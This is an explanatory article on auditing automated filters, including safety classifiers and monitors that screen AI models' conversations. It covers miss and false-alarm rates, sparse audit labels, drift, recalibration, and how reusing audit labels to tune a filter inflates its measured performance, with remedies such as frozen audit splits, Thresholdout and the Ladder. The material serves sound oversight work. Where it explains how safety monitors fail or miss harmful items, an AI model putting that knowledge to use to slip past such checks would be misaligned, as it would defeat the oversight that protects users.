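# Keeping audit results separate from the filter they audit: who should decide on recalibration

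## Filters, audits and recalibration

A filter is an automated system that scores each item passing through it and flags those that score above a threshold. Banks run filters on card payments, email providers on incoming mail, social platforms on posts, and AI companies on conversations with their models. Engineers often call a filter a monitor when it scores the behaviour of another system, such as an AI agent.

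Filters make mistakes, so operators audit them by having a more trustworthy judge, often a human reviewer, decide a sample of cases again. They want to estimate how often the filter errs, and they also want labelled cases to improve it. These aims conflict because once engineers have adjusted a filter to get certain cases right, its success on those cases is no longer evidence of how it performs on others. It therefore matters who decides that a filter needs changing, and on what evidence. The decision might come from the filter's own training process, an independent checker, a fixed rule or a chain of people who must each approve.

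### Scores, thresholds and errors

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple filter run by the image-sharing platform Pinterest. A model reads an image with its text and gives the item a score between 0 and 1, which rises with the model's confidence that the item is of low quality. Items below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Other filters work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for screening exchanges with an AI model, in which a small classifier that uses little compute scores everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one. The system uses both scores to decide what to refuse, which comes to 0.05% of production traffic.

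A filter can err in two directions, and each has its own rate:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{harmful items passed}}{\text{all harmful items}}\qquad\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

Papers on machine learning often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the filter's threshold reduces the miss rate but also causes the filter to flag more harmless items.

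Take a filter that screens 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 2,000 are harmful. It flags 5,000.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Passed | 400 | 994,600 | 995,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The miss rate is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is 3,400 out of 998,000, or about 0.34%, but two thirds of the flagged messages are harmless. Overall accuracy is useless as a guide here because a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate, compared with 99.6% for this one.

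However, nobody who runs the filter has this full table. Reviewers read the 5,000 flagged messages as part of their normal work, so the operator learns the top row. The operator doesn't learn that the 995,000 passed messages split into 400 and 994,600 unless somebody checks those messages too.

### Why audit labels are scarce

Finding the harmful messages that a filter has passed requires an audit of passed messages. A judge more trustworthy than the filter gives each audited message an audit label, harmful or harmless. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 randomly chosen passed messages a day. About one passed message in 2,490 is harmful, so they find an average of 0.8 harmful messages a day, and none on about 45% of days.

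An empty result still leaves room for a lot of harm. If a share $p$ of the passed messages is harmful, then $n$ random draws all come out harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the largest share that remains reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)\approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When none of more than 30 patients has had a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3 divided by the number of patients. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

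For the audit of 2,000 messages, the bound is 0.15%. Applied to 995,000 passed messages, this allows up to about 1,490 misses a day, nearly four times the true number. Since the filter catches 1,600 harmful messages, an operator whose audit finds no misses can only rule out a miss rate above about 48%.

Even when the audit finds harmful messages, it gives only a rough estimate of how many the filter misses. Each harmful message in the sample represents about 500 in the traffic, so the estimate of daily misses can be 0, 500 or 1,000, but not 400. Reviewers would have to label roughly 250,000 passed messages to find 100 missed ones, enough for a standard error of about 10% on the estimated number of misses. At 2,000 messages a day, that would take four months.

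The same arithmetic applies to real platforms. Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content by sampling views, and illustrates its 95% ranges with 18 to 20 views in every 10,000 for adult nudity, which is close to the example's one message in 500. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 views to give a range that narrow. Meta reduces the uncertainty by sampling more heavily where violations are more common, but warns that the rarest kinds of violation still require a very large number of samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Xiaohan Yang, Faisal Farooq and colleagues at Pinterest, describes a similar method. They use a model to steer the daily sample towards risky and widely seen content without biasing the estimate, and a language model labels the sampled content.

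The human reviewers who label messages for an audit can also disagree, sometimes badly. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators each graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the comments. Grading severity is harder than deciding whether a message is harmful, but a second reviewer might still reverse an audit label on a borderline message. With 0.8 finds per audit, one reversal can remove all of the day's evidence.

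### Drift

Four months is also long enough for drift, which is a change over time in the items a filter screens or in what counts as harmful.

The standard for judging items can change even when the items do not. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that touch on antagonism between men and women, and labelled them under the original and revised versions of a moderation policy. The revision changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned model's recall, averaged over four levels of risk, fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

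The traffic can also change. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a study of safety classifiers that screen language models' replies, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out that an operator cannot detect this by watching how much the filter blocks, because harm that gets through does not change the number of blocked items. In the running example, a new scam that adds 400 harmful messages a day, all of which get through, would raise the miss rate from 20% to 33%, while the filter would still flag exactly 5,000 messages. Only fresh labels on passed messages, or some indirect signal that prompts people to collect them, would reveal the change.

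### Three kinds of recalibration

Recalibration is any change made to the filter because of evidence about its errors. Engineers can recalibrate it by moving the threshold, refitting the scores or retraining the model.

The easiest way to recalibrate a filter is to move its threshold. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes the standard practice as tuning the threshold on a validation set of labelled items set aside for the purpose. In its example of an email filter, a small rise in the false-alarm rate, from 1% to 1.5%, sends analysts 750 legitimate emails a day instead of 500. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order in which the filter ranks messages, so to catch a harmful message that scores below 100,000 harmless ones, the operator has to flag all 100,000 as well.

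Refitting corrects a model's output scores without changing the model itself. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right closer to 90% of the time. Bisharat and colleagues compared this kind of adjustment with retraining, testing how well each made a model reproduce the spread of annotators' opinions. On three datasets, covering cyberbullying severity, abuse and irony, adjustment after training captured most of the improvement, and training on the full spread of labels added a little more. This result is useful when a filter's scores are badly scaled. It is less relevant to harmful messages the filter misses, because temperature scaling preserves the ranking when there is a single harmful-or-harmless score, so a harmful message ranked below 100,000 harmless ones stays below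 them.

A richer refit can avoid this problem. Sandoval and Topcu leave the classifier unchanged and fit small statistical models, called probes, to its internal state to estimate whether each verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably mistaken. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. The change in the share of safe items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0.

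Retraining changes the model itself, so it can change the verdict on any message. Sandoval and Topcu keep it as a last resort and carried it out only once. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's recall by an average of 6.3 points over five training runs, but in four of the five the new classifier blocked too many harmless items to meet the earlier standard. It met the standard only after they refitted a probe on top of it.

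Where the filter is a language model working from written instructions, rewriting the prompt counts as recalibration, just as retraining does. It changes no parameters, but Lu and colleagues note that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter the verdict on the same content. Their own system avoids both retraining and prompt edits. It compares each new post with a library of past cases and classifies it by a vote among the most similar ones, so moderators adapt the system by relabelling cases. They accurately call it training-free, but relabelling is still recalibration, because people review labels and change the system in a way that alters later verdicts.

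The right change depends on why the filter missed an item. At Pinterest, Gao and colleagues sort the misses that audits uncover by cause. A badly calibrated score suggests changing the threshold, while a failure to recognize what is in the image suggests improving the model or its training data. If the policy is ambiguous, the remedy is to clarify it. This sorting is sensible, but it requires enough misses to sort, and the audit in the running example finds only about four every five days.

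### How audited cases return to the filter

A day's audit gives the operator 2,000 new labels, perhaps one of which is for a harmful message that the filter missed. The natural next step is to add these labels to the tuning sample, the labelled items that engineers use to choose or fit the filter's settings. The training loop is the repeated cycle in which engineers change the filter, reviewers audit the new version, and the operator adds their labels to the tuning sample.

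It is easy to see why operators like to use audit results to correct the filter. Each missed message in the example takes about 2,490 labels to find, and it is exactly the kind of case the filter gets wrong. Using it only for measurement, while similar messages keep getting through, looks like negligence. Holding labels back for measurement also takes up many of them. When Sandoval and Topcu repaired their probes after simulated drift, a typical episode used 600 labels, half of them to test the repair. Even so, each recall estimate had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, in traffic where harmful items were far more common than one in 500.

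The temptation to use audit results to recalibrate the filter is even stronger in businesses where the labels cost nothing extra. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the logistics company SF Express that recommends decisions in disputes over damaged parcels. Human auditors review every case as part of their normal work, so each review also serves as a label "at zero marginal annotation cost". Software groups the system's errors by root cause. When five or more similar errors accumulate, a revision begins, usually of one or two rules, and the new rules must pass a check against past cases before they take effect. The production system handled 3,349 cases over 22 days, with a human curator writing the rules. In a separate automated version, a language model revises the rules for 5 to 10 dollars a cycle, compared with about 70 hours of expert time.

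As accuracy improves, SF Express plans to let cases in which the system is confident skip human review. Reviewers would then no longer supply free labels for those cases, and nobody would notice a confident mistake among them. The more familiar problem with the loop starts earlier, the first time labels are reused. If an engineer lowers the threshold until the filter catches last week's missed message, then counts that message in the new miss rate, the recorded rate will improve even if the filter does no better on next week's traffic.

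### Decision surfaces

In machine learning, a decision surface is the boundary between the items a classifier puts in one class and those it puts in another. For a filter with a single score, the threshold marks this boundary. *Project Zero for AI Governance*, a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler for company lawyers and security chiefs, instead uses the phrase for the places where AI makes or steers decisions in an organisation. It covers which system made a given decision, using what data, and under whose authority. In one example from customer service, one model drafts replies, another picks out high-priority customers and a software robot issues refunds. These parts may not look like a single AI system, but together they determine what each customer gets.

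The governance sense of "decision surface" is the useful one for recalibration, narrowed to mean a point at which a person or process decides on a change to the filter. Each decision surface has its own inputs and its own decider. If a classifier's threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.75, its boundary moves, but the decision surface is the point at which the change was chosen. The decider could be a manager reading Tuesday's audit figures or a script that runs whenever an audit finds two misses.

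The running example contains several such points. A reviewer rules that a message the filter passed was harmful. Somebody concludes from a handful of these rulings that the miss rate is too high, an engineer picks a remedy, and somebody releases the new version. An automated training loop can do everything after the reviewer's ruling, using the same 2,000 labels at each step. The technology doesn't require this arrangement. An organisation can give these decisions to different people or systems, and can keep some of the labels from whoever tunes the filter.

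## Why an error rate measured on the tuning sample misleads

Suppose reviewers have labelled 100 harmful messages, and engineers adjust the filter until it catches 95 of them. It is tempting to record a miss rate of 5%. That would be a fair estimate if the engineers had finished the filter before they saw the 100 messages, but they used those messages to finish it. The case against the 5% figure rests on three premises:

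1. A good test result is evidence of a good filter only if a bad filter would probably have done worse on the same test.
2. Tuning picks the settings that look good on the tuning sample.
3. Settings can look good on a sample partly through luck in which items it contains.

If all three conditions hold, the error rate on the tuning sample partly reflects the picking and will tend to be lower than the filter's error rate on new messages.

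### Testing the premises

The need for a test that a bad filter could fail comes from elementary probability. A result multiplies the odds that a filter is good by

$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{good filter})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{bad filter})}$$

If good and bad filters are equally likely to show a 5% miss rate on the tuning sample, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing that rate doesn't change the odds that the filter is good. This problem affects only good results. A poor score is still worth taking seriously, because a filter that does badly even on the sample its settings were chosen to suit is probably bad.

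Tuning picks settings by how they perform on the sample, but people sometimes change a filter for other reasons. An operator might lower the threshold until the filter flags 6,000 messages a day because it has hired more reviewers. The operator didn't use the audit labels to choose the threshold, so the 100 messages still give a fair estimate of the new miss rate. Choosing a threshold from the scores of harmless messages alone also keeps the estimate of misses fair, but not the estimate of false alarms.

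The premise about luck has a short proof. Let $e_j$ be the true miss rate of version $j$ of the filter, $\hat e_j$ its miss rate on the sample, and $\hat\jmath$ the version with the lowest miss rate on the sample. Averaged over all the samples that reviewers might have drawn,

$$E\big[\min_j \hat e_j\big]\;\le\;\min_j e_j\;\le\;E\big[e_{\hat\jmath}\big]$$

The left inequality holds because the lowest sample miss rate is never above the sample miss rate of the truly best version, which on average equals that version's true miss rate. The right inequality holds because no version has a lower true miss rate than the best one. So the chosen version's recorded miss rate is too low on average, unless the truly best version has the lowest miss rate on every possible sample.

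The optimism gap is the filter's performance on the tuning sample minus its performance on fresh items. It can be small or large, depending on how much freedom the engineers had to adjust the filter and how many labels they used.

### A threshold that catches 95 of 100

Engineers who want to catch 95 of the sample's 100 harmful messages, with as few false alarms as possible, put the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. Five messages score below it and get through, so the sample shows a 5% miss rate whether the filter is excellent or its scores are random numbers. But random scores require a lower threshold, one that catches about 94% of all harmful messages and also flags about 94% of the harmless ones, or some 940,000 a day in the running example.

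The true miss rate is the share of all harmful messages that score below the sixth-lowest score in the sample. To find its distribution, replace each score with its percentile among all harmful messages. If the scores are continuous, so that no two are tied, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any filter. The true miss rate therefore behaves like the sixth-smallest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1:

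$$\text{true miss rate}\sim\text{Beta}(6,95),\qquad\text{mean}=\frac{6}{101}\approx5.9\%$$

The mean true miss rate is 6/101 because 100 random points cut the interval into 101 gaps of equal average length, and six of those gaps lie below the sixth point. About 62% of samples lead to a true miss rate above 5%, and about 18% lead to one above 8%.

The optimism gap here is less than one percentage point on average, which many operators could accept. The bigger problem is that the measured error rate had to be 5%. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) use the same distribution to study audits that test whether trained models leak private records. They point out that a standard upper confidence bound still holds if the auditor fixes the number of errors in advance. For 5 misses in 100, the 95% bound is 10.2%. This bound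 is valid, but the operator could have calculated it before looking at any messages, because it depends only on 5 and 100.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a real example, with false alarms in place of misses, in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained probes to recognize unsafe requests in one collection of images and text, then applied them to another collection. With the original thresholds, false-alarm rates reached 79.5%. They then reset each threshold so that 5% of the new collection's harmless requests exceeded it, and measured the false-alarm rate on those same requests. The rates for all 16 combinations of model, layer and direction of transfer were then between 4.2% and 5.1%.

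Yet the probes could barely tell safe requests from unsafe ones. A random unsafe request outscored a random safe one 48% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues call the repaired false-alarm rate "in-sample by construction" and do not offer it as an estimate for deployment. The share of unsafe requests caught, 6.4% to 14.4% averaged over layers, was a real test because they had set the thresholds using only harmless requests. In another experiment, they trained and tested filters on the same collection but set the thresholds on separate items, and a 5% target produced false-alarm rates from 2.2% to 6.7%.

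Researchers can still hold one error rate fixed to compare filters on the other kind of error. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On one language model, Ministral 8B, the worst detector caught 2% of unsafe items and the best caught 96%. An operator who knew only the false-alarm rate would have had no reason to prefer one detector to another.

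### The best of twenty versions

Luck can distort the measured error rate far more when engineers compare whole versions of a filter. Suppose they build twenty versions, perhaps by retraining on different data or rewriting a prompt, and each truly misses 20% of harmful messages. They test each version on a separate sample of 100 harmful messages and keep the one with the fewest misses.

Each sample miss rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/100}$, or 4 percentage points. The lowest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution falls on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner appears to miss about

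$$20\%-1.87\times4\%\approx12.5\%$$

An exact binomial calculation gives 12.8%. The engineers would believe they had cut misses by more than a third, but the new version would still miss 20% on fresh messages. A misleadingly low rate is likely, since the chance that at least one of the twenty shows 15% or less is about 94%.

In practice the engineers would probably test all twenty versions on the same 100 messages, which usually shrinks the gap between the winner's apparent and true miss rates. Versions of one filter tend to miss the same difficult messages, so a sample with unusually few of them makes all twenty look better without favoring any one. The winner's advantage comes only from luck that the versions don't share. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two versions' sample miss rates, the unshared part of each rate has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{1-\rho}$ points, and the winner's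 average apparent miss rate is roughly $20-1.87\times4\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

| Correlation between versions | Winner's apparent miss rate | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.7% | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 17.6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

Sharing a sample reduces the optimism gap only if the versions also make similar mistakes on it, as the first row shows. Even then, the shared luck remains in the winner's score as ordinary sampling error. At a correlation of 0.9, this error has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which is larger than the optimism gap, so an unusually easy sample could make all twenty versions look better than they are. The calculation assumes that the engineers built all twenty before seeing any results, which is no longer true once they reuse the sample over many rounds.

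Keeping the winner is still reasonable, because real versions differ in quality and a low miss rate on the sample is some evidence of a low true one. Suppose the true miss rates also vary from version to version, with a standard deviation of 4 points around 20%. With a separate sample for each version, the winner would on average appear to miss 9.4% and truly miss 14.7%. The engineers would have found a better filter, but only half of the improvement they recorded would be real.

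### Double dipping

Neuroscientists argued publicly in 2009 about this mistake of using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, which they called double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked all 134 functional MRI brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the 57 papers' main claims were wrong, since some distortions might be small and some claims might not depend on them.

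Their main demonstration used brain recordings from people who looked at pictures while performing one of two judgment tasks. The researchers first selected the voxels, or small volumes of brain tissue, whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half. It identified both the task and the category of picture with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure produced equivalent results on random numbers.

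The researchers had deliberately used both halves of the data to select the voxels, so they kept the ones in which noise happened to line up across the two. The procedure still looked sound because the classifier never trained on the test half. When they selected voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category of picture fell to about 75% and remained significant. Nobody could have told from the first analysis that only the category finding was real.

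If engineers read all of a filter's audited misses, write new rules for them, and only then set half the cases aside as a test, those test cases have already shaped the rules. People may not notice they are doing this. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between looking at data and testing it, until they lose track of which came first.

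Kriegeskorte and colleagues also explain why the damage depends on how much a procedure can adjust. Fitting even a single number, such as a mean, picks up some noise. A linear classifier with 100 measurements per item can perfectly separate 100 items into two groups, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Similarly, a large model retrained on 100 audited messages may get all 100 right without learning anything that applies to the next one. Reusing data is harmless if the selection would not affect the result when there is no real effect, for example when anatomy alone determines which brain region to study. Otherwise, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend splitting the data. Researchers may then explore one part freely, provided they do not explore it again after looking at the other.

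### Freezing the filter before the audit

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, turns this advice into a procedure called Calibrate-and-Audit. It applies to a classifier that can either commit to a verdict or defer to someone else, and whose thresholds come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds on labelled items so as to guarantee an average error rate on future ones. The procedure has four steps:

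1. Train the scoring model, then leave it alone.
2. Use one set of labelled items, the calibration split, to choose the thresholds, and freeze them.
3. Run the frozen classifier on a second set, the audit split, which played no part in choosing the thresholds.
4. Count the events of interest, such as wrong verdicts or deferrals, and compute a confidence interval for each rate.

Because the thresholds no longer move, each audited item is like a toss of the same biased coin. If the frozen filter has a true miss rate $p$, the number of misses among $n$ fresh harmful messages follows a binomial distribution:

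$$K\sim\text{Binomial}(n,p)$$

An operator can then use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on the binomial distribution without a normal approximation. If the threshold from the earlier example lets through 8 of 100 fresh harmful messages, the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 15.2%. This is wide, but the result is informative because the number of misses could have been 2 or 20.

Zwart's Appendix D explains why the same interval fails if the operator computes it on the calibration split. Write $M_i=1$ if the filter misses message $i$ and 0 otherwise. When the engineers put the threshold at the sixth-lowest of 100 scores, the $M_i$ must add up to exactly 5, so the variance of their sum is zero. Each $M_i$ has variance $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$, and therefore

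$$0=100\times0.0475+100\times99\times\text{Cov}(M_i,M_j)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{Cov}(M_i,M_j)\approx-0.00048$$

Because the total number of misses is fixed, a miss on one message makes a miss on any other less likely. This dependence is negligible for any single pair, but across all 9,900 ordered pairs it cancels all the variation the count would have if the messages were independent, a standard deviation of about 2.2 misses. Zwart gives the general formula for the covariance between two messages, $-k(n-k)/(n^2(n-1))$, when the count is fixed at $k$ out of $n$.

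The procedure's guarantee covers only choices the operator made before the audit. Zwart limits the exact guarantee to rates named in advance for one fixed classifier. It also requires the audited items to resemble future traffic, and they may not if the traffic drifts or the sample is unrepresentative. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the exact bound behind the rule of three, which holds only if the auditor fixes the system and the sample size beforehand. An auditor who keeps adding items until the results look good enough needs a different calculation.

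A fresh audit measures the filter now in service, but an operator who plans regular refits of the threshold may also want to know how much the results would vary between refits. *EgoOddball* (2026), a study of early warnings of robot failure, compares intervals for accuracy with and without uncertainty in the thresholds. For one family of warning scores, the median interval width was 0.186 with fixed thresholds and 0.269 when the calibration data were also resampled.

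When harmful examples are scarce, splitting the data leaves few for either tuning or auditing. If there is no audit split, Zwart suggests leaving out each item in turn, recomputing the threshold from the rest, and testing the omitted item against that threshold. Removing one item moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranking, so the recomputed filters closely resemble the real one. On one toxicity dataset, this method estimated the rate of one kind of wrong verdict at 7.3%, compared with 7.0% on a separate audit split. But Zwart can prove little about the method and recommends it for planning, not certification.

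### When thousands of labels are enough

An engineer might object that this is too strict for a threshold, because a single number fitted to thousands of labels hardly overfits.

The objection is often right about the size of the gap. If the engineers had 5,000 harmful messages and set the threshold to miss 250 of them, the true miss rate would follow a Beta(251, 4750) distribution. Its mean is 5.02%, which is 0.02 percentage points above the measured 5%, and 95% of samples would lead to a true rate between about 4.4% and 5.6%. Holding back half the labels to correct such a small average error would be a waste.

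The same pattern appears in medicine, where researchers who study depression questionnaires often choose the best cutoff score and report its accuracy on the same people. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, describe an earlier study that repeatedly drew samples from 13,255 people screened for postnatal depression. This practice overstated the share of depressed people identified by 7 percentage points on average with samples of 100 people, and by 1 point with samples of 1,000. Levis and colleagues found that the overstatement also shrank with sample size in data on 44,503 people who had answered a different questionnaire.

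Only the harmful labels count toward a miss rate, though, and in the running example reviewers would have to label 2.5 million random messages to collect 5,000 harmful ones. Depression research has a milder version of this problem. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which the median number of participants was 194 and the median number with depression was about 20.

Collecting more labels also doesn't solve the problem if engineers set the threshold to hit the target error rate exactly. In one simulation, Zwart set thresholds for a 10% error rate using 100 calibration items, and the error rate over the next 100 items exceeded 10% in 41% of runs. With 500 calibration items, it did so in 42% of runs. More labels make the overshoots smaller, but they remain about as frequent. Zwart uses the Beta distribution to choose a stricter threshold, which cut the share of runs above 10%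 to 9.6% with 100 calibration items. In the earlier example, catching 96 of the 100 messages instead of 95 would cut the chance of a true miss rate above 8% from 18% to 9%.

An error rate measured on the tuning sample misleads most clearly when an operator tries many thresholds, keeps the one with the best result, and reports a confidence bound as if there had been only one. The privacy audits that Dorseuil and colleagues examined often do this. An auditor runs an attack that guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data, then uses the attack's error rates to calculate a minimum for how much the model leaks. At 95% confidence, this minimum should exceed the true leakage in at most 5% of audits. When it does, a sound system can appear to break its privacy guarantee. In simulations where the auditor kept the best-looking threshold, the minimum was too high in 1.8% of audits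 with 100 samples of each kind, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. Larger samples reduced the overstatement, but they also narrowed the margin of error that should have covered it.

An operator can correct for choosing the best threshold on the same data without splitting that data. If twenty candidate thresholds are listed in advance, computing each bound at 99.75% confidence instead of 95% keeps the overall chance of error within 5%, whichever threshold is chosen, but makes the bound looser. Alternatively, the auditor can set thresholds on separate runs, as *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) does. Dorseuil and colleagues advise choosing among such methods before seeing any scores, because an auditor who tries several valid methods and reports the most favourable bound is again selecting a result after seeing the data.

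## Reusing one audit set over many rounds

The calculation for the best of twenty versions assumed that the engineers built all twenty before seeing any results. In a training loop, they build one version, test it on the audited messages, and use the results to build the next. Using the same audit set every time is called adaptive reuse, because every version after the first is tested on messages whose earlier results helped shape it.

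Adaptive reuse can mislead engineers far more than testing many versions does. Suppose they try twenty small changes, none of which affects the true miss rate. On the audit set, each change moves the measured miss rate up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the engineers test the changes separately and keep the best one, the measured rate falls by about 1.9 points on average.

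Now suppose they test the changes one at a time, keep each one that lowers the measured rate, and try the next change on top of it. A change they discard contributes nothing, and one they keep contributes its lucky improvement, so the average contribution is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4 points. If the changes affect different messages, so that their effects add up, the measured miss rate falls by

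$$20\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 8.0\text{ points}$$

while the true rate stays where it was. The engineers ran twenty tests either way. But by keeping or discarding each change in turn, they chose one of $2^{20}$ possible filters, over a million, and the audit set made the choice for them. A statistical correction for twenty tests doesn't account for the rest of the million.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the traditional advice to keep the test set in a "vault" and bring it out only at the end of the analysis. When an operator keeps revising a filter, the analysis has no such end.

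### How many labels twenty rounds require

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, describe a system that tells developers how many test labels they need. Suppose an operator plans $T=20$ rounds and wants every version's measured error rate to be within $\varepsilon=0.02$ of its true rate, with 95% confidence that all twenty are (so $\delta=0.05$). For one version fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. If the engineers fix all twenty versions in advance, the twenty chances must add up to no more than 5%:

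$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 800}{0.0008}\approx 8{,}400$$

This formula no longer applies when each version depends on earlier results. The simplest remedy is to collect 8,400 new labels for every round, or about 167,000 in total.

Engineers can also reuse one hidden set if they learn only a little from it each round. Suppose they receive one of $m$ possible answers about each version. A particular sequence of answers leads them to a particular next version, so it is possible to count every version that could ever arise and make the guarantee cover them all. Hubis and colleagues get

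$$n>\frac{T\ln m+\ln\frac{2m}{(m-1)\delta}}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For the twenty-round example, the formulas give these totals:

| What engineers learn in each round | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all twenty versions exist | 8,400 |
| Pass or fail | 22,800 |
| One of 5 ranges | 45,100 |
| One of 100 values | 119,800 |
| Everything, with a fresh set each round | 167,000 |

A miss rate reported to a tenth of a percentage point has roughly a thousand possible values. With that many, the reused set would need 177,000 labels to keep the guarantee, which is more than fresh sets would need.

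These figures all assume that reviewers draw the items at random from the traffic the filter will face, and that this traffic does not drift during the twenty rounds. If the set is reused, engineers must also learn nothing about it except the permitted answers. A reviewer who describes a missed item to them, even casually, breaks the guarantee. The figures are worst-case requirements, and a smaller set will often be accurate enough.

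For a miss rate, however, all of these labels must be for harmful messages. In the running example, about four in 2,000 random messages are harmful. At 2,000 labels a day, collecting 8,400 harmful messages would take nearly six years, and collecting 167,000 would take more than a century.

### The reusable holdout

The idea of restricting what engineers learn comes from research on holdout sets, which are labelled data that analysts set aside for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a "reusable holdout" that analysts can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Applied to a filter, it would work like this:

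1. An engineer submits a version, and the algorithm computes its error rate on both the tuning sample and the hidden holdout.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns the rate on the tuning sample. The engineer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout rate with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
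4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that limits each record's influence on the result. If no single audited message can change the answers much, engineers cannot fit the next version to that message's peculiarities.

Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on random data. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 strongest, and combined them into a classifier. It appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the reused holdout, although no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Each chosen attribute had matched the labels slightly too often by luck, and the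 classifier added up the effects of 500 such coincidences, much as the engineers did with their useless changes.

With Thresholdout, the analyst got an estimate that was accurate to within the 4-point threshold. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, Thresholdout did not prevent the analyst from finding a good classifier.

The experiment used much looser settings than the mathematical proof requires. In the twenty-round example, the proof's formula requires about 28 million labels, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, but the theorem still gives operators no guarantee for an audit of ordinary size.

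### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked on a more specific problem. Companies such as Kaggle run machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how well each team's best submission did on hidden labels. Teams can use these scores to tailor their next submission to the hidden labels. The Ladder limits the feedback as follows:

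1. Choose a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. Compute the error rate of each new submission on the hidden set.
3. If it beats the best published rate by more than the margin, publish the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best rate again.

A team whose submission improves by a third of a point therefore sees no change in its score and can't tell whether the submission got better or worse. This hides the small fluctuations that the engineers in the example collected one by one.

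The proof relies on counting the possible histories of what a team has learned from the leaderboard. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of one percentage point there can be only about 100 published improvements, however many submissions the team makes. Each history is determined by which submissions produced an improvement and what rate the leaderboard showed each time. There are therefore few enough histories for the guarantee to cover the submissions that could follow from each one.

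In exchange, the Ladder guarantees less than the formulas above. It gives an accurate error rate for the best submission so far and no separate estimate for the others. Its worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. For 20 submissions and a total error of 2 points, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 4 million labels, far more than collecting fresh sets would. For 20,000 submissions, it requires only about 7 million. The bound suits a competition with thousands of entries but is of little use to an operator planning twenty releases.

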